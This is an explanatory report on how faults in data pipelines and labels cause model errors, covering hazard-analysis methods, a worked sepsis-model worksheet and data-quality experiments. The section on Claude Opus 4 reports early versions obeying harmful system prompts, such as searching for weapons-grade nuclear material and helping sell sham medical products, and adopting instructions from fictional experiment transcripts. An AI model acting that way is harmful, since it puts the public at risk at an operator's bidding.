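For unclear images, developers can keep annotators' disagreement as a soft label, which gives each class its share of the votes. If seven of eleven annotators see a pedestrian and four see a cyclist, the label is 64% pedestrian and 36% cyclist. Penquitt and colleagues found that the shares in their data matched expert judgement fairly well, but their first attempts to train detectors on soft labels brought only small gains. Developers can also mark a doubtful area and leave it out of training. When Zhang and colleagues did this instead of treating such areas as background, their detector's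 miss rate fell by 1.33 percentage points.

For a car, a majority vote is the riskiest way to resolve disagreements between annotators. If four of eleven annotators see a pedestrian and seven see a signpost, the vote labels the shape as background, although a careful driver would slow down. Developers could instead set a lower threshold for pedestrians and accept more false alarms, but that threshold should come from the safety requirements, not the labelling team.

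## What can go wrong in ingestion, preprocessing, splitting and augmentation?

An image and its label can be right when the car records them and wrong by the time training starts, because software copies, converts, filters, splits and alters the data in between. Many faults in this software produce no error message. We can follow a night image from the invented road dataset through these steps. Its record contains the picture, the time, the car's speed and a box around a pedestrian.

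### Ingestion: lost, repeated and mismatched records

When a car sends its recordings over a network, messages sometimes get lost. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping a copy of each message and resending it if it is lost. But if the message arrived and only the confirmation was lost, resending it creates a duplicate record.

Combining tables can also repeat records. Suppose the developers match each image with the weather report for that hour, and the weather file contains two reports for 9 p.m. Every image from that hour then appears twice.

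Losing one frame can mislabel hundreds of others. Suppose a clip has 1,000 frames with one box each, frame 501 goes missing, and the software matches images with boxes by their position in the list. Frame 502 gets the box meant for frame 501, and so on to the end of the clip, so 499 images have the wrong box. Neighbouring frames look alike, so each box is only slightly out of place and someone checking a few images may not notice. Comparing the totals would reveal the error, because there would be 999 images and 1,000 boxes.

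Schmitt and colleagues, mostly from the self-driving company Torc Robotics, describe a similar problem when sensor clocks disagree. A car at 72 km/h travels two metres in a tenth of a second, so a small delay between the camera and the laser scanner can put a pedestrian in the wrong place. They also warn that sensor software changes during a project, so recordings from different months may differ in format.

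### The lost Covid-19 test results

In autumn 2020, an ingestion fault omitted 15,841 positive Covid-19 tests from the reported daily figures for just over a week. The same thing could happen to a training set, though this case did not involve a learned model.

Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) traced the delay to the process that loaded laboratory results into its reporting system. The laboratories supplied plain text files. According to BBC News' *Excel* (2020), an automatic process copied these into spreadsheet templates in an old format that could hold only about 65,000 rows. When a template was full, the process left out the remaining cases. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, estimate that the missing cases were 15 to 20% of all cases in England in that period.

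The published figures still looked believable. The dashboard showed 6,968 new cases for 2 October, but the Strathspey Herald reported that another 4,786 were missing, about 41% of the correct total of 11,754. Comparing the rows sent with the rows received would have exposed the gap.

Silent data losses can also last until someone notices them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes a software reset on the Cambrian railway line in Wales that left trains without data on speed restrictions. Six trains completed their journeys before the driver of the seventh noticed the problem.

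The effects of the Covid-19 fault were much harder to establish than the number of lost rows. Patients received their results as usual, but contact tracers got the cases late. A preliminary model suggested that the delay might have led to up to a third more infections and 30 to 40% more deaths. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, later compared 15,285 affected people with 43,742 others who tested positive at about the same time. Tracing typically took six days instead of three. There was some sign of extra infections outside the home. Among contacts one step further along the chain, 7.9% caught the virus, compared with 5.9% in the other group. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly, although deaths were too rare to rule out a small effect.

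The harm from truncating a training set file would depend on how the developers had sorted it. Truncation would remove the newest images from a file sorted by date, and it might remove the entire "wheelchair user" class from one sorted by class name.

### Preprocessing: defaults, units and filters

If the speed sensor fails, our night image may reach storage intact but without a recorded speed. Preprocessing software often fills in a default value, which later software cannot distinguish from a measurement.

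The error on the Qantas flight mentioned earlier began when a travel agent left a field blank. An airline employee took the blank to mean that everyone in the group was an adult, so the booking system counted each of 87 schoolchildren as 87 kg. The same assumption had caused no loading problem on the outward flight, so one uneventful run is poor evidence that a default is safe.

**Units** cause trouble when the wrong number is still plausible. Developers often standardise an input by subtracting its average μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ, a measure of spread:

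z = (x − μ)/σ

Suppose the training speeds are in km/h, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. After normalisation, a speed of 80 km/h becomes 1.5, which is clearly fast. If one group of cars records miles per hour, the same speed is recorded as about 50 and normalised to about 0, which means average. A check for impossible speeds would accept both 80 and 50. If the cars recorded metres per hour, the value would be 80,000, and almost any check would catch it.

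**Filters** can remove most of the rare cases in a dataset even when they delete little of the data overall. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show someone lying in the road, and a filter for faulty images deletes 60% of these and 1% of the rest. It removes 1,059 images, about 1.1% of the total, but leaves only 40 of the 100 rare ones. The team should count deletions for each important group as well as overall.

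Schmitt and colleagues recommend automated checks that "detect and handle" outliers, duplicates and missing values. This is sensible if a person reviews the outliers, but risky if the checks delete them, because dangerous events are often outliers.

The order of the steps also matters. *From Silos to Systems* gives the example of a filter that runs before missing values are handled. If the software stores an unknown speed as 999, an outlier filter may discard the whole record, including a usable picture of a pedestrian.

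### Different processing in training and in use

The program that prepares camera images for the detector in a car is often not the one that prepared the training data. The two programs may shrink images differently, put the colour channels in a different order or fill in missing speeds with different values, so the detector receives different numbers than it would have received for the same scene in training.

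This is easy to confuse with distribution shift, in which the conditions change. Here the road, the camera and the pedestrian can be exactly as they were in training. Collecting more images would not help, because they would go through the same training program.

Ordinary testing can miss this fault because the test images usually pass through the training program too. The detector may then score 98% in the laboratory and do much worse in the car. A better check is to send the same raw recordings through both programs and compare the outputs number by number, before the detector makes any prediction.

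In a HAZOP, the team could apply the guideword "other than" to the live processing step, with the training program's output as the design intent, and ask whether the live output differs from it. A team that examined only the stored dataset would have no reason to ask this.

### Splitting: how test answers leak into training

Leakage can occur even if no image appears in both the training set and the test set. Suppose the 100,000 road images come in clips of ten frames, and the developers put a random 80% of the images in the training set. A test image has no neighbour in the training set only if the other nine frames of its clip are also in the test set, and the chance of that is about 0.2^9, or one in two million. Practically all 20,000 test images therefore have a near-copy in the training set, and the detector can do well on the test by memorising particular streets and people. Splitting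 by clip keeps near-copies in the same set, and splitting by city also tests whether the detector works in unfamiliar streets.

Leakage from the future is harder to spot. *From Silos to Systems* examines a Dutch system meant to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies before they suspect it. One hazard is that the training data may include information that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis, perhaps an order for a blood test. A model that relied on the order would score well on old records but would not have it when the early warning is needed. To find this fault, a team can record when each input becomes available and compare that with the time of prediction. The guideword would be "after", applied to the time an input becomes available.

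Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in published research. They reported 294 affected papers in 17 fields, compared with 329 papers in the 2022 preprint. By May 2024, their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews.

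The table below gives the number of those reviews that list each problem. One review can list several, and the examples are invented.

| Problem | Example | Reviews, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | Testing a detector on its training images | 14 |
| Related examples in both sets | Frames from one clip in both | 11 |
| Preprocessing both sets together | Filling in missing speeds with an average that includes the test set | 10 |
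| Choosing inputs with both sets | Keeping the blood tests that best predict the test patients' diagnoses | 9 |
| Inputs that should not be available | Predicting sepsis from a prescription for it | 7 |
| Biased sampling | Leaving doubtful cases out of the test | 6 |
| Duplicates | The same scan in both sets | 4 |
| Leakage over time | Training on 2022 and testing on 2021 | 4 |

Leakage is widespread, but these counts don't measure what share of all research has it. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their original count as a lower bound, partly because errors in code may not be visible in a paper. The total also depends heavily on which fields have been thoroughly reviewed. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of the 171 papers it examined, and those 156 make up about a quarter of the 648 papers in the total.

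Leakage can invalidate a paper's main conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan checked four studies in which complex models appeared to predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. In one, the researchers filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two others wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better in any of the four studies.

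They also note that nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers. A HAZOP based only on a description of the pipeline would probably miss such errors too, so the team needs someone who can inspect the code. A checklist could help that person. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes one with 32 items, which 19 researchers agreed on.

### Augmentation: when a mirrored sign keeps its old label

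Developers often mirror training images to get more examples. A mirrored pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but a mirrored "turn left" sign shows an arrow pointing right. If the software keeps the label "turn left", the mirrored image is mislabeled.

The damage can be severe because the mistake is systematic. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of "turn left" and "turn right" signs, and the software mirrors half of each without changing the labels. Half of the resulting images with a left-pointing arrow are then labelled "turn left" and the other half "turn right", so the labels contain no information about direction.

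When developers mirror training images, they can swap the labels of turn signs, but they should leave images of speed limit signs unmirrored because a mirrored speed limit does not match any real sign. If they mirror images of pedestrians, they must also mirror the bounding boxes, or a box may surround empty pavement. For example, in an image 1,000 pixels wide, a box that runs from 100 to 160 pixels from the left edge should run from 840 to 900 after mirroring.

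Other alterations can remove what the label describes. Darkening our night image further may leave no visible pedestrian inside the box, and cropping may cut the pedestrian out altogether. It is therefore worth checking a sample of altered images from each class with their labels drawn on.

Unlike many pipeline faults, the mirrored signs should show up in testing, because developers don't normally mirror test images. If they looked at results for each sign, they would see that the model confuses left and right. But augmenting the data before splitting it creates a new leak. With an 80% training share, four out of five test images would have an altered copy in the training set.

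### Two faults in the training of Claude Opus 4

Language models go through similar pipelines, with text in place of images. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large collection of text, then fine-tune it on smaller datasets that shape its behaviour. Anthropic disclosed faults in both stages in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the company tested the model.

The first fault was a missing dataset. Testers found that early versions often obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer supplies at the start of a conversation. One version, told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. In another test, early versions almost always complied with instructions to help sell sham medical products.

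While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. The final model's compliance rate on the medical test fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models.

Anthropic did not think the missing dataset was the only cause of the problem, and it also needed several kinds of changes to its fine-tuning methods. Fortune (2025) reported that restoring the dataset largely solved the problem, but because Anthropic made the other changes as well, the improvement does not show how much harm the missing dataset did.

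A HAZOP could describe the fault as the guideword "no" applied to a dataset in the training mixture. A simple check is to compare the list of datasets the developers intended to use with the list the training program loaded. Tests of the model's behaviour led Anthropic to discover the omission before release.

The second fault was incomplete records. About 150,000 transcripts from a published experiment entered the pretraining data without the system prompts that explained the experiment's fictional setting. An early version of the model sometimes treated details of the fiction as real, including instructions to protect the interests of an invented chicken company, Jones Foods. Anthropic thinks the number of transcripts and their distinctive format contributed. It added training examples that largely removed the behaviour, and its small follow-up experiments suggested that wider effects were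 very unlikely.

This was also leakage, because Anthropic could no longer rely on tests based on that experiment. Anthropic now puts machine-readable markers in the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can more easily exclude those transcripts from training data.

### ML FMEA: a list of failures for each step

FMEA starts from a failure and works forward to its effects. Schmitt and colleagues adapted it to an eleven-step machine learning pipeline that runs from requesting data to analysing feedback from the finished product. Their ML FMEA template lists possible failures, causes and recommended practices for each step.

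The team rates each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ratings. In an invented example, a silent loss of rare images might score 8 × 3 × 9 = 216, and a format error that stops the program might score 4 × 6 × 1 = 24. The team would then give the silent fault priority, even though it happens less often. The ratings are judgements, and multiplying them does not make them more exact.

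The ML FMEA template has a column of guidewords, which makes the method closer to a HAZOP than you would expect from its name. The column has these entries for preprocessing.

| Guideword | Cause | Recommended practice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardise data cleaning |
| Incorrect | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automate the creation of input features |
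| Too little | Developers prepare the input features inadequately | Document every transformation |

The first practice suits its cause, but the others suit theirs less well. Automation would not correct a mix-up between miles and kilometres and could repeat it in every record. Documentation helps someone trace a poor choice of features but doesn't improve the choice.

None of the eleven steps is dedicated to labelling, splitting or augmentation, although the template does warn against a test set that depends on the training data. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) fills one of these gaps by adding a step for constructing the correct answers, or the reward signals in systems that learn from rewards. It also adds rating criteria specific to machine learning and a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards in the whole system. Step Zero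 matters most for safety, because without it a team could rate a data failure as severe without knowing what the model controls.

### STPA: the people who prepare the data

In STPA, analysts start from the losses they want to avoid, then work out which decisions or commands could lead to them. *From Silos to Systems* applies STPA to the preparation of training data for image generators. The analysts identified three hazards: poor-quality text-image pairs, harmful content, and a lack of diversity.

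The analysts drew a diagram of an automatic filter and two teams: a responsible-AI team that sets requirements for the data, and a product team that designs the filter and chooses its thresholds. They then asked how each instruction could be unsafe. It could be missing, wrong, too early or too late, or applied for too long or too short a time. They found 22 unsafe possibilities across four kinds of instruction.

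Several scenarios concerned requirements that arrived late or not at all, which can let the wrong data through even if nobody makes a technical mistake. The analysts linked these scenarios to all three hazards. In one, the responsible-AI team has too many reviews to complete, so the product team goes ahead with old or default filters. In another, the product team does not explain how people will use the model until it is too late to adapt the requirements.

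The 22 findings did not take much time to produce. After eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, the lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours studying each stage. However, the analysts had little public information about how companies prepare such data, so they relied on a published description of one model, Parti, and made assumptions about which team was responsible for what. Another company might divide the work differently and have different weak points.

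### What these methods add to a guideword study

STPA's questions resemble the guidewords "no", "other than", "early" and "late". The main difference is that STPA analysts apply them to instructions between people and software, whereas a HAZOP team applies them to the dataset. The HAZOP team might record "too few non-English images" and give an aggressive filter as the cause. STPA is more likely to reveal that the product team chose the filter before anyone told the team which languages mattered.

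ML FMEA is more likely to reveal failures at steps that a team examining the dataset would overlook. For example, its first step covers data requests sent too late, and its deployment step covers being unable to return to an earlier version of the software. It also gives the team a useful starting point when no one on it has built an ML pipeline before.

These differences are inferred from how the methods work, because neither paper compares its method with a HAZOP of the same pipeline. Neither method makes guidewords unnecessary. The 2025 ML FMEA does not list the mirrored "turn left" sign among its failures, and the STPA study has no augmentation step. A HAZOP team that treated augmentation as a node and applied "other than" to label value would have a good chance of finding this failure.

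## What does a completed analysis of one dataset look like?

Suppose four hospitals want a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its organs. The hospitals and their data, targets and figures are invented, but the evidence behind the worksheet comes from published studies, including several on a sepsis model already in wide use.

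### The model, its hazards and its four nodes

The operating domain is adults in the emergency departments and general wards of the four hospitals. It excludes maternity and intensive care. Every 15 minutes the model calculates a risk score from a patient's age, medical history, vital signs and test results. If the score passes a threshold, a nurse receives an alarm and examines the patient.

The team considers two hazards. The first is a missed patient, where staff have not recognised that someone has sepsis and no alarm comes in time. The second is ignored alarms, where staff have had so many false alarms that they no longer respond. Lowering the alarm threshold makes missed patients less likely but ignored alarms more likely.

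The hospitals will accept a model that misses at most 30% of patients with sepsis and flags at most ten patients for each true case. These targets are realistic. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model on 198,494 hospital visits. At one threshold, the model missed 17.6% of patients with sepsis and flagged 8.7 patients for each true case.

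The training data covers 120,000 hospital stays, and the team writes down a design intent for each node.

| Node | Design intent |
|---|---|
| Extraction | Every adult stay in the operating domain from 2021 to 2025, with the time of each result and order. Each hospital's share of the records is close to its share of the patients |
| Labelling | Every patient who had sepsis carries the label, with the time of onset |
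| Cleaning | Each test has one unit, blanks stay marked as blanks, and no input exists only because staff already suspected sepsis |
| Splitting | All of a patient's stays are in the same set, and the test set comes from the latest year |

The labelling intent is incomplete until the team defines sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same visits and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of them. The team chooses the broadest, Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure. Even error-free labels based on the narrowest definition could cover at most 41% of the patients who meet Sepsis-3.

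### The worksheet

The team marks each entry in the two consequence columns "measured" if a published study observed the effect in a deployed sepsis model, "inferred" if the effect follows from how models learn or from related measurements, and "guessed" if the team is relying on its own judgement.

| Node | Deviation | Cause | Model error | Hazard | Detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
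| Extraction | No + test result: no blood count in the first hour | Nobody ordered the test, or the laboratory was slow | Unreliable early scores (measured) | Missed patient (inferred) | Count missing results by hospital, hour and patient group | Display "no score yet" and keep the manual check |
| Extraction | More + origin: 70% of records from a teaching hospital with 40% of the patients | It joined the shared record system first | Worse ranking of patients at the other hospitals (inferred) | Missed patient or ignored alarms (guessed) | Compare shares; test each hospital separately | Collect more records elsewhere; set a threshold for each hospital |
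| Extraction | Before + age: records from before the hospitals began testing every feverish patient | The team wanted more data | Scores too high after a routine test (inferred) | Ignored alarms (guessed) | Plot tests per patient by month | Drop the older records |
| Extraction | No + coverage: no stays during a large virus outbreak | The team left out 2021 and early 2022 as untypical | Many more alarms in an outbreak (measured) | Ignored alarms (inferred) | Compare the dates with outbreak records | Restore the records; agree when to pause alarms |
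| Labelling | Other than + thing measured: billing codes instead of clinical diagnoses | Codes were already in the database | Low scores for patients who seldom get the code (inferred) | Missed patient (inferred) | Clinicians review charts | Relabel using clinical criteria |
| Labelling | Late + label time: onset hours after treatment should begin | The criteria wait for organ failure | Alarms come too late (inferred) | Missed patient (guessed) | Ask clinicians when they would have treated | Move the label time earlier |
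| Cleaning | Other than + unit: bilirubin in µmol/L among values in mg/dL | One laboratory uses a different unit | Scores too high for patients with healthy livers (inferred) | Ignored alarms (guessed) | Compare typical values by machine | Convert the values; reject results without a unit |
| Cleaning | After + time available: orders that show doctors already suspect sepsis | Nobody compared the times | Few useful warnings before doctors act (measured) | Missed patient (inferred) | Retest on scores from before the first order | Remove these inputs |
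| Splitting | Part of + separation: one patient's stays in both sets | Software split by stay | Test result too good (inferred) | Either hazard, because the test hides a weak model (guessed) | Search for shared patient numbers | Split by patient |

None of the hazard entries is "measured", because the studies compare scores with diagnoses and do not track what staff did after each alarm. The amount of harm that ignored alarms would do is also uncertain. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where departments used sepsis alerts, but this is an association across many kinds of alert system.

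### Which rows match problems in real hospitals?

Most of the evidence concerns the Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic Systems supplies to hundreds of American hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own tests. It flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis had both been flagged and not received timely antibiotics.

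**Billing codes** were part of the explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had trained the model on cases billed as sepsis and defined onset as the time a clinician intervened. The researchers tested it against a different definition, which may explain some of the gap between claimed and measured accuracy. Codes can also change without any change in patients. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites a study in which recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after changes to American coding and payment rules.

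The most direct evidence is for **treatment orders**. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they included only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they included only scores from before the first sign that doctors were testing for or treating sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

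The orders probably explain only part of that last drop, because any model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a drop of 0.15 for Epic's model.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, better than the first version at every one. Using the Sepsis-3 definition, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors also use when they suspect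 sepsis. Epic changed the labels, the algorithm and where the model is trained all at once, so these results don't show how much each change helped.

**Missing tests** remain a problem in the second version. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, the threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of all cases. Staff may have recognised some of the excluded patients without an alarm. The worksheet counts blanks by patient group because women, Black patients and publicly insured patients had fewer test orders in the intensive-care records examined in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*.

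**Differences between hospitals** are large, but more balanced records may not remove them. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the first version of the model did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common. The second version's performance still varied after each health system tuned it on local records. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so the worksheet calls for a separate threshold at each hospital.

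**Changes of practice** can also do serious damage. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) describes replicas of commercial sepsis models, built from published lists of inputs. The AUC of the replicas using Epic's inputs fell by 0.08 to 0.20 over time, mainly because American hospitals adopted new diagnosis codes in 2015. The invented hospitals changed their testing policy rather than their diagnosis codes, so the entry is only "inferred", though Finlayson and colleagues warn that routine test orders can artificially raise risk scores.

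The **virus outbreak** row reflects the surge in sepsis alerts early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The study did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

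The evidence for the other rows is less direct. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025), 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* reports that missing or inconsistent units affect up to 14% of laboratory records in some systems. Neither source measured the effect on a deployed sepsis model, and none of the evaluations above tested what happens when one patient's stays are in both sets.

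### Three rows become data requirements

The team now turns three deviations into requirements. Each has an owner, who must stop the training run if the check fails.

| Deviation | Requirement and threshold | Check | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing codes instead of clinical diagnoses | At least 87.5% of patients with sepsis carry the label | Clinicians read patients' notes until they have found 200 with sepsis; at most 16 may lack the label | Lead sepsis clinician |
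| Bilirubin in mixed units | Every result has a unit, and each machine's monthly median is within a factor of two of the overall median | A script checks every delivery of data | Laboratory data manager |
| Orders that reveal the diagnosis | No training example uses information recorded at or after the first order for antibiotics, blood cultures or lactate | A script compares the times | Data engineer |

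The factor-of-two threshold for bilirubin, a substance that builds up when the liver fails, is a judgement. One mg/dL equals about 17 µmol/L, so the threshold allows for real differences between patients but still catches a machine that uses the wrong unit. Checking for impossible values would be weaker, because a reading of 10 is possible in both units. It is normal in µmol/L and a sign of serious liver trouble in mg/dL. The script must run before labelling, because the organ-failure scale also uses bilirubin and a wrong unit could create a false sepsis label.

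The threshold for orders is zero because the design intent allows no such information. Only the label threshold comes from the tolerable miss rate.

### How the miss rate sets the label threshold

Let M be the highest tolerable miss rate, 30%. Let m be the miss rate among patients whose kind of sepsis the labels capture. The team assumes 20%, close to the result from Dutta and colleagues. Let u be the share of patients with sepsis who lack the label. If the model misses all of these patients, its total miss rate is u + (1 − u)m, so the requirement is:

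u + (1 − u)m ≤ M

u ≤ (M − m)/(1 − m) = (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125

The labels may therefore miss at most 12.5% of patients with sepsis, which gives the 87.5% threshold.

The derivation assumes that the model misses every patient of the kind that the labels miss. If labels were missing at random, unlabelled patients would resemble labelled ones, and the model could rank both groups equally well. With a suitable alarm threshold, it would still miss only about 20%, however many labels were missing, as long as enough remained to learn from.

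*Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compared billing codes with patients' charts at ten German hospitals. It found that 34.4% of patients with severe sepsis had the right code, and that the share of sepsis cases with a code ranged from 10.7% to 58.5% across hospitals. With labels this incomplete, the formula gives a total miss rate of about 72%. If the omissions were random, it would stay at 20%.

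The truth is probably somewhere in between. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* (Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues, 2025) found septic shock, the most severe form, in 70% of the coded patients but only 41% of the uncoded ones, so severe cases were less likely to be left uncoded. But the groups also overlapped. Pneumonia was the source of infection in 51% of coded patients and 60% of uncoded ones, so a model trained on the coded patients might recognise many of the uncoded ones. The 87.5% threshold is therefore a cautious limit, and failing it does not prove that the model will miss too many patients.

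Relabelling by the Sepsis-3 criteria would not completely solve the problem. Hospitals usually apply these criteria to records by treating an order for cultures and antibiotics as the sign of a suspected infection. As Wong, Currey and colleagues point out, this misses patients with sepsis who never received that treatment, and they are the ones who most need an alarm. The clinicians checking the labels must therefore read the notes instead of searching for the same orders.

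They also need a large enough sample. If the labels missed 12.5% of patients with sepsis, a random sample of 200 patients with sepsis would include 16 or fewer unlabelled patients only about 3% of the time, so passing the check is good evidence that the labels miss a smaller share. But if 4% of stays involve sepsis, finding 200 cases means reading about 5,000 charts. Schwarzkopf and colleagues reduced the work by sampling more patients who had long stays or intensive care, then weighting the results to represent all patients. The invented hospitals could do the same with long stays, but would have to recalculate the limit of 16 to allow for the weights.

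## Do controlled experiments link each data defect to a predictable model error?

Only three of the nine model errors in the sepsis worksheet were "measured". The team inferred the other six, and an experiment could show whether it was right. In such an experiment, researchers add a known defect to clean data, retrain the model and see how its errors change. Most studies that compare several defects this way use tables, such as customer records. A wrong age in a customer record is not much like a blurred pedestrian in a photo, so the results may not carry over to camera images.

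### Six defects and fifteen algorithms

In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) tested six kinds of data defect on 15 algorithms and nine datasets, split evenly across three tasks. Classification predicts a class, such as whether a customer will cancel a phone contract. Regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house. Clustering sorts examples into groups without using labels.

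For classification and regression, they trained models on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. They added increasing amounts of each defect to the training data, the test data or both, and averaged the results of five runs. Adding defects only to the test data simulates a model trained on clean records and then used on bad ones. The last three columns give their overall ratings of the effect.

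| Quality dimension | Defect they added | Guideword and parameter | Classification | Regression | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent representation | Several names for one value | Other than + value format | Low | Low | Low |
| Completeness | A placeholder, such as −1 for an age | No + input value | High | High | High |
| Feature accuracy | Wrong categories, or random noise in numbers | Other than + input value | High | High | High |
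| Target accuracy | Wrong labels | Other than + label value | High | High | Low |
| Uniqueness | Exact duplicates | As well as + number of examples | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Target class balance | Some classes much rarer than others | More or less + class proportions | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

A HAZOP team could not copy these ratings into a worksheet, because they combine the effects of defects in training data with those of defects in the data a model receives in use. The difference is clearest for missing values. In classification, blanks in the training data did surprisingly little harm, and the loss of performance was not significant while fewer than 40% of values were missing. When only the test data had blanks, performance eventually fell below that of always predicting the most common class.

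The effect of **wrong labels** depended mostly on how many there were. Budach and colleagues scored classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most members of a class and rarely puts others in it. With up to 20% of training labels wrong, most algorithms lost no more than 10% of their F1. Wrong test labels made models look worse than they were, by up to about 10% when 20% of the labels were wrong. Wrong labels had no real effect on clustering, which does not use labels.

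**Wrong input values** in the training data often did little harm until they reached a threshold, which differed between datasets, and then did a great deal. When a trained model was given wrong input values in use, its performance fell steadily as the inputs got worse, which makes the loss easier to forecast. **Duplicates** hardly mattered except in small datasets. In a set of 1,000 bank loans, they sharply lowered the scores of a decision tree and a small neural network because the copies gave too much weight to individual customers.

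**Class imbalance** had little effect on classifiers' F1 scores until it became extreme. F1 depends only on the predicted classes, so it would not reflect the inflated risk estimates that balancing can cause.

The algorithm sometimes determined whether a defect did any harm. On a dataset of used cars, random errors in the recorded prices badly damaged tree-based models but barely affected linear regression, which averages out such errors. When Budach and colleagues gave the same value several names, linear regression often failed abruptly, while ridge regression, a version that penalizes extreme weights, held up better. Adding duplicates improved the results of one clustering algorithm.

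*The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to 19 algorithms. Harmouch, one of its authors, said in the lecture *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) that this version has ten datasets and 5,640 experiments.

### What happens when real errors are repaired?

Errors that researchers add at random may do more or less harm than real ones. In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) therefore took 14 datasets that already contained errors, cleaned them with automatic tools and compared the results before and after. They used seven algorithms and 20 random splits of each dataset, then applied a statistical test to decide whether cleaning had helped, harmed or made no clear difference.

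| Error | Comparisons | Cleaning helped | No clear difference | Cleaning harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 294 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Outliers | 560 | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Wrong labels | 182 | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Inconsistent names | 56 | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 112 | 11% | 67% | 22% |

Cleaning helped in 35% of the 1,204 comparisons, made no clear difference in 51% and did harm in 14%. For missing values, Li and colleagues compared filling them in with deleting the incomplete rows, so harm in those comparisons means that deletion worked better.

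The cleaning tool often caused the harm. Duplicate-detection tools also deleted records that were merely similar. Only the Clothing dataset had real labelling mistakes, and Li and colleagues had to add mistakes to four others. Automatic correction of Clothing's labels did harm in 9 of 14 comparisons, but correction by people gave better results than the best automatic method. A "harmed" result is therefore poor evidence that the original error was harmless.

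The 47% figure for wrong labels is also misleading for a team that examines training data. Correcting test labels improved the score in 75% of comparisons, because it changes which answers count as right. Correcting training labels improved the score in only 19%, made no clear difference in 59% and lowered it in 22%. In most of these datasets, no more than 5% of the labels were wrong, and that amount also did little damage in Budach and colleagues' experiments.

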